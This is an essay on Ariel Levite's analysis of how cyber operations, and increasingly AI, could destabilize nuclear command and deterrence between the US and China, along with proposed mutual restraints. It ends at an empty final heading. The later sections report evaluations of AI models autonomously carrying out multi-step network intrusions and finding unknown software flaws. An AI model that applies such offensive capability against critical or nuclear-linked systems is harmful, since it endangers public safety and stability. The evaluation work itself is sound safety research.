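# Ariel (Eli) Levite on Military AI Norms, Cyber Conflict and Nuclear Stability

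## Levite's career and his use of nuclear history to understand cyber conflict

Ariel (Eli) Levite is an Israeli security scholar and former defense and atomic energy official. He writes on nuclear policy and on how digital technology affects relations between armed rivals. Most of his writing on digital technology concerns cyber operations, which use computer code to spy on, disrupt or damage an opponent's systems. He treats artificial intelligence (AI) as one development within cyber conflict. He has worked on these questions with Chinese and American experts, notably in a 2021 joint study of cyber threats to nuclear command.

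Levite took his doctorate at Cornell and spent 25 years in the Israeli civil service. He headed the defense ministry's Bureau of International Security and Arms Control, served as deputy national security adviser for defense policy to Prime Minister Ehud Barak, and from 2002 to 2007 was principal deputy director general for policy at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. In 2008 he joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Carnegie's page *Ariel (Eli) Levite* lists him as a senior fellow in its nuclear policy and technology programs; an older version called him a nonresident senior fellow. He is also a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, whose page *Ariel E. Levite* lists Carnegie as his principal affiliation. His earlier work includes "Never Say Never Again" (2002–2003), an article on why states give up nuclear weapons programs.

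### Two rivals in a crisis

Levite's argument relies on a few concepts from nuclear strategy, which one example illustrates. Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, have sent warships toward a strait that both claim. B keeps some of its missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, so that enough would survive an attack for B to retaliate with devastating force. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. While both states have it, there is strategic stability between them, meaning that neither would start a war or, if war came, think a first strike on the other's strategic forces feasible.

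For that capability, B needs not only missiles but also radars and satellites to warn of attack, channels to inform its leaders and carry their orders to the submarines and launchers, and electricity to keep everything running. These supporting systems make up its nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Suppose one of B's communications satellites is dual-use, meaning here that it serves both conventional and nuclear forces. (Levite also uses the term for technology with civilian and military applications.) A's intelligence service hacks the satellite's ground station to learn where B's warships are going, and B's technicians find the intruders' code.

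B's leaders cannot be sure whether the code is there to copy messages or to block them. If it can block them, A may be about to cut B off from its own missiles. B disperses its launchers and raises its alert level. A's analysts notice, and A does the same. This is a security dilemma, because each side's attempt to protect itself frightens the other into responding in kind. If fighting results, it is inadvertent escalation, because A intended only to copy B's messages.

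Perkovich and Levite describe this danger in *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of a book they edited in 2017. A state that finds an intruder in its command or early warning systems may feel pressure to use its forces while it still can, even if the intruder wanted only intelligence. They add that secrecy within intelligence agencies increases the danger, presumably because officials managing the crisis may not know that their own side is inside the other's network. The two governments can't easily clear up the confusion, because the intruding state would have to admit the break-in or the other would have to reveal that it had found it.

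### The book of fourteen analogies

*Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite 2017) grew out of conversations with officials in seven countries, including Russia and China. Cyber operations were new to most senior officials, who repeatedly turned to history to make sense of them, not always aptly. Levite and his Carnegie colleague George Perkovich took four revised essays from an earlier American collection, *Cyber Analogies* (2014), and commissioned ten more. Four chapters compare cyber weapons with older instruments such as spies, drones and precision-guided munitions. Five examine what a cyber war might resemble, using cases such as the railway mobilizations of 1914 and Pearl Harbor. The last five, which contain the nuclear comparisons, discuss how to prevent and manage cyber conflict.

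The editors are wary of historical analogies, including their own. President Lyndon Johnson defended the war in Vietnam by pointing to Munich, where concessions had only encouraged Hitler. Vietnam then became the standard argument against later interventions. In the 2015 debate over the Iran nuclear deal, opponents invoked Munich and supporters invoked the 2003 war in Iraq. Perkovich and Levite conclude that people will use analogies whatever scholars advise, and that where a comparison fails deserves as much study as where it holds. Because they thought the field was changing too fast to recommend policies to particular governments, they offered general principles instead.

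Steven Miller, of the Belfer Center, wrote the chapter on nuclear comparisons for Perkovich and Levite, and he finds more differences than similarities. Nuclear technology arrived in August 1945 as a working weapon held by one government, and its civilian uses came slowly and often disappointed. The internet began as an obscure US military project in the late 1960s, spread through commerce, and became a security problem because so much of civilian life had come to depend on it. Miller then takes the four ideas that states used to learn to live with nuclear weapons (deterrence, damage limitation, arms control and nonproliferation) and applies each to cyber threats.

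Deterrence works by making retaliation certain and unbearable. Miller thinks it may still have some force when states launch cyber attacks as part of a wider conflict. It weakens when the attacker may be a criminal gang or a single person, when the victim cannot tell who attacked, or when the attacker has little to lose online. North Korea, for example, depends far less on networks than the United States does, so a threat to retaliate in kind should worry it less. There is also no agreement on what counts as unacceptable damage from a cyber attack. A government could threaten conventional or even nuclear retaliation instead, but Miller thinks such threats fit only a small subset of attacks.

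In nuclear strategy, offensive damage limitation meant destroying the enemy's missiles before launch. This applies less well to cyber conflict, because an attacker can work from other people's computers and shows no visible sign of mobilizing, so the defender has neither a clear target nor a warning. Defensive damage limitation applies better, since states can harden networks, duplicate important functions and prepare to recover quickly, although Miller expects some vulnerability to remain, as it did in the nuclear case.

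He rejects nonproliferation outright as a model. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, few states can produce either, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect civilian plants that handle them. Cyber tools have already spread, and nobody controls a comparable choke point.

The nuclear experience with arms control applies only partly to cyber conflict. The big US–Soviet treaties limited objects that each side could count, often by remote surveillance, and malicious code can't be counted. But arms control also includes hotlines, consultations and other confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. Miller sees room for these because cyber attacks leave so little time to work out what has happened.

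### Authority to act without asking

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, and the cybersecurity researcher Kenneth Geers wrote their chapter for Perkovich and Levite about the history of pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes commanders in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. American leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be always available, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. They also wanted firmer civilian control than they had over any other weapon. These aims conflict if Washington is the first target. When only the president can order retaliation, an enemy might prevent it by killing the president.

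Dwight Eisenhower accepted pre-delegation reluctantly and wrote parts of the instructions himself. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch nuclear weapons. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended changing it to allow a response against only one of the two countries and to require a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. Pre-delegation cost almost nothing and preserved the legal chain of command. It also required enormous trust, because a commander who can act after losing all contact with Washington must hold everything needed to issue a valid order, and could make an unauthorized order look valid to everyone below.

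Feaver and Geers see the same pressures in cyber conflict, where attacks come fast and exploit flaws that only the attacker knows, and where few political leaders understand the technology. The nuclear precedent may even understate the problem of speed, since a cyberattack can do all its damage before a commander has weighed any evidence. This raises the question of whether software should respond by itself, and Feaver and Geers think leaders could readily approve that for defensive actions.

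Two differences between nuclear and cyber conflict weigh against broader pre-delegation. A ballistic missile can be traced to its source, while most cyber investigations end at a hijacked and abandoned computer. Cyber attacks also do not threaten annihilation, which was the reason for accepting the risks of nuclear pre-delegation. When malicious code turned up on US Central Command's networks in 2008, the Pentagon could not identify the culprit precisely, but it banned removable flash drives worldwide. Feaver and Geers therefore expect any advance authority to cover mainly defensive measures like this ban. They would allow a disabling counterstrike only if nothing else could stop a grievous attack.

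Feaver and Geers are not quite consistent about speed. In their case for pre-delegation, attacks move at nearly the speed of light, but in their case against it, operations move at human speed, through many steps at which a defender can intervene. Both can be true, since an attacker may prepare for months before doing damage in a moment. But then much of the useful work is catching intruders early, and they point out that network administrators already have the authority to do that.

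In their closing chapter, Perkovich and Levite accept that states need not be constantly ready to retaliate against cyber attacks, because these are less dangerous than nuclear ones. They briefly mention that militaries were trying to build AI into autonomous fighting systems, including in cyberspace, while most states were still working out who could authorize which operations. Their most important addition is a direct link between cyber and nuclear conflict, beyond the parallel between them. A state that might use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war, such as Pakistan, could fear a cyber attack on its nuclear command and give its commanders launch authority sooner than it otherwise would. This would revive the nuclear problem that Feaver and Geers treat as history.

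### What Levite himself carries over

In *Adopting Nuclear Experiences to the Cyber World*, an interview first published in Chinese in Cis Magazine, Levite (2018) made his own comparison of nuclear and cyber weapons, drawing largely political parallels. Governments have relied heavily on nuclear weapons since 1945 without detonating one in war, by issuing threats that deter enemies and reassure allies. He saw cyber weapons beginning to serve the same purposes.

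He was less hopeful about restraint in the use of cyber weapons. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, important people believed that a limited nuclear war was possible, and states developed "tactical" weapons to fight one. He thought that by 2018 only Russia and Pakistan retained traces of that belief. He considered the equivalent belief about cyber conflict partly justified, because attackers can often achieve local, temporary and reversible effects. He therefore thought catastrophic cyberattacks were unlikely and expected more and more small ones.

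Levite doubted that nuclear institutions would work for cyberspace. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states kept their weapons and promised eventual disarmament, while the rest renounced such weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In the 1960s the two superpowers could largely impose these unequal terms. Levite said very few countries would now renounce cyber weapons on similar terms or believe that anyone could verify the promise. He also considered the IAEA an unsuitable model because it is an organization of governments, and some of the most important players in cyberspace are corporations. He preferred ICANN, the nongovernmental body that coordinates internet names and addresses. His two priorities were for governments to commit to refraining from premeditated cyber attacks that could cause widespread suffering and destabilize the international system,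 and to reduce the chance of miscalculation.

He did not think that such commitments had to wait for trust. "Norms and distrust always co-exist in some form," he said. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. Norms are unnecessary between states that have no suspicions of each other and pointless between states whose distrust is total. Nuclear rivals cooperated to a significant degree without ever overcoming their distrust. Levite was not fully confident that cyber rivals could do the same, but he was inclined to think that something useful was possible.

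### Invisible, private and hard to verify

Digital technology is invisible, largely in private hands and very hard to verify, which makes nuclear history a less reliable guide to it. Perkovich and Levite acknowledge most of these differences. They call verification of arms limits "practically infeasible" for cyber technology, and they note that private contractors run many of the systems on which military logistics depend. These differences rule out treaties that work by counting weapons, but they weaken the reasoning about crises much less. In the example of A and B, the danger came from B's fear of losing its ability to retaliate, and the invisibility of the code made that fear worse.

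The objection has more force against norms. If A promises to stay out of B's nuclear command systems, B cannot check, and a search that finds nothing proves little. Perkovich and Levite report rapid progress in tracing cyber attacks to their perpetrators, mostly through intelligence work, though they warn that this progress encourages states to use private proxies. Better tracing helps when someone breaks a promise by damaging something, but it helps far less with quiet spying, which starts the trouble in the example. The editors also acknowledge that none of their fourteen analogies involves war between nuclear-armed states, so the method has to rely on reasoning about incentives for the case that matters most for nuclear stability.

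Much the same dispute has arisen over AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison argue that AI is software with uses across the whole economy, that private companies lead its development, and that outsiders cannot easily monitor it. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" face several of the doubts that Levite raised about an IAEA for cyberspace.

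Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, answers that many uses of the analogy do not require close similarity. Scholars can adapt concepts from nuclear strategy, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they rework mutual assured destruction into a situation where rivals deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them. Scholars can also draw warnings from nuclear history. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in US dominance, and an AI agreement that froze one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Such bold early plans also make it easier to discuss ambitious ones now.

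Perkovich and Levite gave a similar defense of cyber analogies. Its weakness is that if a comparison is useful whether or not it fits, no result can count against the method. A fairer test is whether the comparison changes a conclusion. Miller's chapter passes this test because it separates the parts of arms control that need countable objects from the parts that do not.

Applying Levite's reasoning to AI is an inference from his work on cyber operations, and the two technologies differ on verification. Developing advanced AI requires specialized chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and several works that Hatz reviews propose controlling them somewhat as states control uranium. Miller found nothing comparable for cyber tools. Hatz also notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that hardware controls lose much of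 their effect if a trained model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) leak. Chip controls affect who can build powerful AI, but they would not reveal whether a military has put a trained model into its warning or command systems.

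## How cyber operations and AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence

In *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021), Levite, Lyu and colleagues explain how hacking could help turn a crisis between the United States and China into a nuclear war that neither government wanted. The United States bases its policy toward Russia on the idea that each could destroy the other, but it has never accepted this as a basis for its policy toward China, whose arsenal is far smaller. Chinese experts fear that Washington wants to be able to destroy that arsenal in a first strike. American experts worry more that China will use force against its neighbors and try to stop the United States from helping them.

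### From spying to pressure to strike first

A government has good reasons to break into a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and some of them are defensive. The access may give it early warning of an attack, or reassurance that none is coming. If the rival raises its nuclear alert level, detailed intelligence may show whether it is preparing to attack or afraid of being attacked. A government might also let the rival discover the intrusion, hoping the rival will lose some faith in its weapons and behave more cautiously. In an extreme case, the government could use its access to disable part of the system, which may look less risky than bombing it.

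The victim of an intrusion can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, because a hacker who wants to disable a command network must first explore it from the inside, as a spy does. Levite and colleagues quote a veteran cyber operator: "when you are in, you are in." The victim's technicians have to work out whether they are looking at a malfunction, an accident or an attack, who is responsible, which systems are affected and whether worse is coming. Even long investigations rarely answer all of these questions, and the intruders themselves may not know exactly what their code will do.

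Secrecy and complexity hide the danger from leaders. NC3 systems mix decades-old equipment with modern parts added piece by piece, and they depend on outside systems with weaker protection. Few people have clearance to see the whole, and even they struggle to understand it. The officials who run nuclear forces and those who run cyber operations work separately and seldom talk. A cyber operator may therefore propose entering a network without knowing that nuclear forces use it, and the leader who approves the operation may not know either.

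Each side also misjudges how the other sees it. Chinese experts appear to believe that China is the weaker cyber power, and they assume Washington understands that China could not disarm the United States. They may therefore underestimate how threatening Chinese spying inside American NC3 would seem. American analysts who doubt China's weakness, or its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, would consider it a grave threat.

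All this can produce the pressure to act first that Perkovich and Levite described in 2017. A frightened government may also take smaller steps, such as pre-delegating launch authority or planning to launch as soon as sensors report an attack. These steps make nuclear weapons harder to disable but easier to launch by mistake. Cyber weapons add a similar pressure because they are most effective at the start of a conflict.

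The last step is the least certain, because a government that finds an intruder might become more cautious. Levite and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that states are reluctant to give up such operations because they hope to deter rivals. But they argue that the possible harm could far exceed the benefit.

### Four scenarios and an illustration

Levite and colleagues single out four kinds of scenario:

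1. One state spies inside the core of the other's NC3. The victim may take the intruder's foothold as preparation for war, including an attack on its nuclear forces.
2. One state spies in a dual-use or supporting system, such as an early-warning network or a power supply, perhaps without realizing that nuclear forces depend on it. The victim may draw the same conclusion.
3. One state attacks a dual-use or supporting system with no nuclear purpose in mind. The attack may still weaken the victim's nuclear forces, or seem designed to.
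4. A state that deeply distrusts its rival and doubts its own defenses overreacts to a problem that may involve no hacking at all. It might blame a technical fault on the rival, or believe a false warning of incoming missiles.

They expect four kinds of consequences. The worst is a deliberate nuclear launch by a state that fears losing its weapons. A weapon could also go off by accident or without authorization, for example if damaged communications prevent leaders from withdrawing launch authority they had delegated. A crisis could escalate as malware spreads or officials blame the wrong culprit. Finally, a state's lasting doubt about its own deterrent could drive an arms race that makes later crises more dangerous.

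These scenarios can combine, as in a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan. Chinese hackers enter the ground network of American early-warning satellites, which serve both conventional forces in the Pacific and nuclear commanders. The hackers plan no damage and only want to learn how quickly the Americans would notice a conventional missile attack. American technicians find them and suspect that China is about to blind the satellites. Washington responds with a cyber attack on the command network of China's missile force, hoping to delay its conventional missiles.

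Levite and colleagues point out that China may use one command system for both its conventional and its nuclear missiles. If leaders in Beijing saw their nuclear communications failing, they might suspect the disarming strike they have long feared, disperse their launchers and prepare nuclear warheads. American satellites would detect the movement, but American officials might no longer fully trust the satellites. Either government could still withdraw its hackers and explain what they were doing, but it would have to admit to the hacking in the middle of a crisis.

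Perkovich and Levite gave a shorter version of the argument in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, published in Defense One. They list five factors that aggravate the US–Chinese security dilemma: secrecy, the similarity between spying and preparing an attack, dual-use command systems, malware that spreads beyond its target, and the separation of cyber staffs from nuclear staffs. Because malware can spread, the American code in the illustration might have reached China's nuclear communications even if they had been separate. Perkovich and Levite want leaders to assume that the other side will eventually discover any such operation. They also want independent "red teams" to assess the risks, rather than the people who propose the operation.

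The hackers might also have come from a third country. Levite and colleagues describe a third party posing as China or the United States, and either country posing as a third party or acting through proxies. Outside the nuclear field, Russian hackers reportedly took over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries, and malware used against the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged traces that pointed to North Korea. Investigators eventually connected both operations to Russia, but leaders in a nuclear crisis might have to decide before such an investigation was finished.

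Levite returned to the subject in 2022 in *Can the World Avoid a Cyber-Nuclear Catastrophe?*, in The National Interest, where he distinguishes three levels of threat. At the physical level, an attack might cut off electricity or disrupt satellites. At the digital level, it might interfere with the command functions themselves. At the cognitive level, it might distort leaders' understanding of what is happening. Cognitive attacks may require the least technical success, since leaders who suspect their information is false may decide badly even if it is accurate. Levite also worries about civilian power plants and stores of spent nuclear fuel, where accidents can happen if operators can no longer monitor them.

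He concluded that the available remedies were costly or politically painful, and that governments might not act until they had experienced "a true close call." Each step of his argument is plausible, but no publicly known crisis between nuclear-armed states has gone through all of them, and the 2021 study does not estimate how likely such a crisis is.

### What Levite has said about AI

AI takes up only a few sentences of the 2021 study, which Levite wrote with six co-authors. Adding AI to early-warning, reconnaissance and command systems may make them harder to understand, both for a state's own operators and for its adversaries. Levite and his colleagues expect AI in NC3 to increase the likelihood of the fourth scenario, in which officials mistake a fault for an attack or receive a false warning. They also think a government that has lost confidence in its NC3 may feel pressure to compensate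 by using AI in analysis and decision-making. They warn that this could lead to unintended escalation unless it is done with great care. Levite's 2022 article does not mention AI, and searches found no later statement by him on AI and nuclear deterrence.

Together these remarks suggest a vicious circle that Levite and his co-authors do not describe. Fear of hacking could lead a state to adopt AI, which would make its systems harder to understand. Officials would then find it harder to rule out a hack.

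### Confidence in the ability to retaliate

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz supports the first part of this circle. He argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. Senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as inferior, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including the long-range Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted by automation. He acknowledges that there is still too little evidence to test his argument properly.

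Developers would have to train an AI early-warning system on simulated nuclear attacks, because there is no large dataset of real ones, and operators might then trust the system too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz fears that a future officer in Petrov's position would defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to flag and following its bad advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

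Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest early on, when people believe that a technology works better than it does. Later they may trust it too little and ignore good warnings, until experience corrects their expectations. AI could also help, because an algorithm that identified launches quickly and accurately would give leaders more time to think. He thinks many predictions of disaster are exaggerated, because militaries want systems that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation.

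That reassurance is stronger for AI that a military has chosen and tested than for the situations that concern Levite, in which leaders must interpret someone else's code during a crisis. Horowitz himself notes that shared conventional and nuclear command systems could put nuclear forces at risk in a purely conventional war. Confidence in retaliation depends on communications as well as hidden missiles, so a rival that gets inside a state's NC3 can weaken that confidence even if it cannot find the state's submarines.

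### Whether AI could end mutual deterrence

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie fellow, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed whether AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. An attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons, disable its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or intercept whatever it fired back. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think all three will remain very difficult. Winter-Levy sees cyber operations as the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, and the hardest to assess.

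American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) alone consists of more than 150 systems. An attacker would need to disable as much of it as possible at once, using malware it could not test on the real networks. The attacker would probably also need long-term access to those networks, and its discovery could start the war the attacker hoped to win quickly. Even if the attack succeeded, the victim might retaliate. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may order a nuclear response if an attack has destroyed the country.

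This is a strong argument against expecting a deliberate disarming attack, but a much weaker answer to Levite. The attacker's doubts about its malware restrain only the attacker, because the victim cannot see them. The longer an intruder stays inside a network, the more chances the victim has to find it and assume the worst. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take this risk seriously. Winter-Levy expects frightened states to build more warheads, move their mobile launchers faster or delegate launch authority, any of which could preserve deterrence while making accidents more likely.

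In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could undermine the threat of retaliation that has restrained the great powers since the 1950s. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this might happen if AI advanced faster than rivals could adapt. One reason is that a state could use AI to learn much more from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and its rivals might not notice. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake the country on such a system's output, even if it appeared to locate every Chinese weapon, but China could start worrying about the system without believing it was perfect.

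### Easier intrusion

AI has recently become much better at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability with "cyber ranges," simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

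In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular tested models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard," compared with 17 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated "Elite." Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that because the model had done so well in early tests, the company could not rule out what it calls "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.

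NC3 should be much harder to attack than these ranges. AISI states that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for setting off alerts. A nuclear power watches its command networks closely, keeps parts of them off the internet and uses backup systems that run on different software. An intruder would also have to stay hidden, perhaps for months, and an alert in NC3 could start a crisis.

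These differences protect the core of NC3 better than they protect the systems around it. Power companies and other outside suppliers may have networks more like those in the tests, and two of the scenarios that Levite and colleagues describe can begin there. More capable models also make more third parties capable of intrusion. AISI found that the gap between the best models and openly downloadable ones, which outsiders can run without a company's supervision, had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. That finding covers progress only up to February 2026, so it does not show how soon downloadable models will match the latest advances.

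Defenders can use AI too, and Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is already incorporating it into NC3 cybersecurity. Better defenses should stop more attacks but also uncover more intruders whose purpose is unclear. By Levite's reasoning, each discovery could cause alarm unless governments have a way to ask each other about it.

For now, AI inside NC3 seems to be a smaller concern than hackers' use of AI. Scharre and Depp write that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns more urgently in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that integration has begun without the necessary safeguards. Both may be right, since even a low-priority program can move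 faster than its safety reviews.

AI can also affect a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear system. According to Scharre and Depp, the Pentagon has used it to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. This resembles the cognitive threat Levite described in 2022, but it can arise without an enemy causing it. Human control over nuclear use would not remove the danger, because AI may already have selected and summarized what the leader sees.

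## US–China dialogue and proposed limits on military cyber operations and AI

In October 2018, Levite and Lyu Jinghua, a visiting scholar at Carnegie who studies US–Chinese defense relations, argued in *China Military Science* that governments could reduce some of these dangers by agreeing on limits. The Chinese army's Academy of Military Science sponsors the journal. Their *Chinese-American Relations in Cyberspace* (2019) is an updated English version of the article.

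The United States and China both want the digital economy to grow, both expect to lead it, and both would lose if the internet split into rival national networks. Yet each came to see the other's domestic decisions as hostile. When US regulators repealed net neutrality, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, a rumor spread in China that the change would let Washington launch cyber attacks or cut off China's internet access. Americans read drafts of China's cybersecurity law as a way to extract source code and trade secrets from foreign companies. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal commercial secrets online. They largely kept to the agreement at first, but by 2018 Americans increasingly doubted that China was complying.

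Levite and Lyu concede the usual objections to arms control in cyberspace, including that verification is "anywhere between difficult to impossible." They answer that its aims still apply: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if it comes, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. A technology that can start or widen a war gives rivals a reason to pursue those aims even if they can't count each other's weapons.

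Levite and Lyu propose four measures. The first is a glossary, because the US and Chinese governments understand terms such as "cyber attack" and "cyber weapon" differently, and so do agencies within the same government. Until the two sides agree on what counts as an attack, nobody can tell whether either has kept a promise not to attack. The other measures are restraint in certain operations, better channels for sharing information, and protection for the integrity of digital products. To improve the channels, they would build on a 2014 agreement in which the two defense ministries promised to notify each other voluntarily of major military activities. Each side could also invite the other to observe its cyber exercises.

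Restraint gets the most attention because a government can adopt it quickly, without negotiating or ratifying anything, and tell its rival privately. Levite and Lyu worry that both countries would have reason to launch cyber strikes early in a crisis. The United States might use its better tools to disable Chinese forces that could obstruct American deployments to East Asia, while China might attack American transport and logistics networks first to delay those deployments. Levite and Lyu consider nuclear command the most urgent of the targets that states might agree to spare.

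Levite and Lyu thought such steps would make no progress without support from top leaders, so they also sketched a bargain between the two presidents. Washington would recognize, without endorsing, Beijing's right to monitor and control the internet at home. Beijing would accept the American view of self-defense in cyberspace and do much more to stop attacks launched from Chinese territory. It would also agree that the rules governing other weapons in wartime apply to cyber weapons. The exchange is uneven because a US president could grant recognition in one statement, while China's compliance would take years to judge. Washington would also have to tolerate censorship, which Levite and Lyu acknowledge Americans oppose on principle.

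Two months later, Lyu and Levite (2019) published a shorter plan in the Cipher Brief, *Is There Common Ground in U.S.-China Cyber Rivalry?*, without the bargain over censorship. They called for a quiet dialogue among the two governments' agencies. The dialogue would put a handful of targets off limits, including nuclear command, critical information infrastructure and financial data. They said they couldn't tell whether either side's fears were fully justified, but had no doubt that both sides held them sincerely.

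### A study in two languages

In 2017, Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese think tank, began an unofficial dialogue on nuclear command. In such dialogues, often called Track II, experts outside government discuss what officials will not or cannot. The experts first made sure that both governments would welcome the research, though neither promised to endorse the results. They met in Washington, Beijing and Shanghai and held more than ten seminars online. They consulted, among others, a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command and professors at the Chinese army's National Defense University. They revised the English and Chinese texts together, word by word, and published both in April 2021.

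Because the teams used only public sources, Levite and colleagues admit that they do not know in detail how well either country could attack the other's NC3 or defend its own. Relying on public sources also meant that officials could discuss the paper without revealing secrets or presenting its concerns as their government's position. Levite and colleagues also recorded where the Chinese and American participants disagreed, which shows the obstacles each proposal would face.

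### The proposals and who objected

The least controversial proposal concerns each government's own procedures. Levite and colleagues want officials to review every cyber operation at five levels:

1. Policy: how would people at home and abroad react if they discovered it?
2. Technical: will the code do what its designers intend, could it spread, and could someone capture it and use it against its makers?
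3. Operational: does a clear chain of command control it from start to finish?
4. Intelligence: what sources and methods would discovery cost?
5. Legal: do both the tool and the operation comply with domestic and international law?

A government could do all this alone and in secret, and the study records no objection. But because of the secrecy, a rival would notice a lapse only when it found a badly judged operation in its networks. American experts saw no sign that China vetted operations as carefully as Washington did. Washington's own standards may have been slipping, since a 2018 presidential directive reportedly made it easier to approve operations short of the use of force. Levite and colleagues suggest that each side at least describe its procedures to the other.

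A far more ambitious idea is a pledge not to enter the core of the other side's NC3 through cyber operations at all. Levite and Lyu had asked in 2019 for restraint in attacking nuclear command. The 2021 pledge would rule out cyber spying there as well, which makes sense if the victim can't tell spying from preparation for an attack. Governments could still gather intelligence on nuclear forces by other means. The pledge could take three forms:

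- **Agreed description:** the two sides agree on which kinds of component are off limits, such as command posts, early-warning satellites, the links between them and their power supplies.
- **Shared list:** each side names particular parts of its own system. The other side would not break the pledge by accidentally entering something missing from the list.
- **Notify and withdraw:** neither side discloses anything in advance. A government that finds an intruder in what it considers core NC3 tells the suspected state, which must leave immediately or give a reassuring explanation. A wrongly accused state could help find the culprit.

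Any of these could be limited to peacetime. A breach of any of them would come to light only if the victim found the intruder and identified it correctly. "Notify and withdraw" deals with this best because it specifies what both governments should do after a discovery, but it requires the victim to reveal what it can detect.

Chinese participants generally welcomed the pledge and expected it to reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and keep its forces on higher alert. They also doubted that China could attack American NC3 effectively, and suggested that it was therefore not inclined to try. The American experts largely found the pledge inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any war, wanted the United States to keep the ability to disable Chinese missiles, and doubted that Beijing would keep its word. Self-interest probably influenced both positions,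 since a state gives up less by promising restraint if it doubts it could carry out the operation.

The Americans preferred smaller steps, such as having cyber and nuclear staff study the risks together in secret and work through them in tabletop exercises. Levite and colleagues add that, in the meantime, leaders could privately tell each other that they would regard interference with their NC3 as a grave threat.

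Under another proposal, both countries would declare that only the authority that could approve nuclear use may decide to attack the other's nuclear weapons or NC3, whether with missiles or by cyber means. Senior leaders would also accept responsibility for what their cyber operators did, even if the operators acted without orders. Outsiders could not see who had approved an operation, so a breach might never become known, but a leader could no longer blame an overeager subordinate. The study records no objection to this proposal either. Its main limitation is that it covers only deliberate attacks on nuclear systems, while much of the danger that Levite and colleagues describe comes from spying or from attacks with no nuclear purpose.

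They also suggest a ban on attacking satellites that provide early warning and other strategic services. The ban could cover every kind of attack or only some, for example allowing jamming but forbidding spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a system false signals. One practical advantage over the pledge on core NC3 is that neither side would have to reveal which systems belong to its nuclear network. A victim would probably notice quickly that a satellite had stopped working, though it might need longer to rule out a fault. Levite and colleagues don't say who would object, but they note that the United States seeks superiority in space and that Russia and China want to prevent it. Many of these satellites are dual-use, which makes them tempting targets in a conventional war.

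The American and Chinese positions were reversed on third parties. Both sides agreed that a third party posing as one of the two countries could be extremely dangerous. Under the proposed commitments, each government would control hackers who work under its direction, operate from its territory or use tools it developed, and would restrain allies it can influence. The Americans thought that Chinese action on this would help build trust, but the Chinese experts doubted that such commitments were feasible in the political climate of the time. To prove a breach, the victim would have to trace the attack and then show that the other government could have prevented it. Levite and colleagues suggest a designated diplomatic channel through which a government could deny involvement.

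### Trust first or concrete steps first

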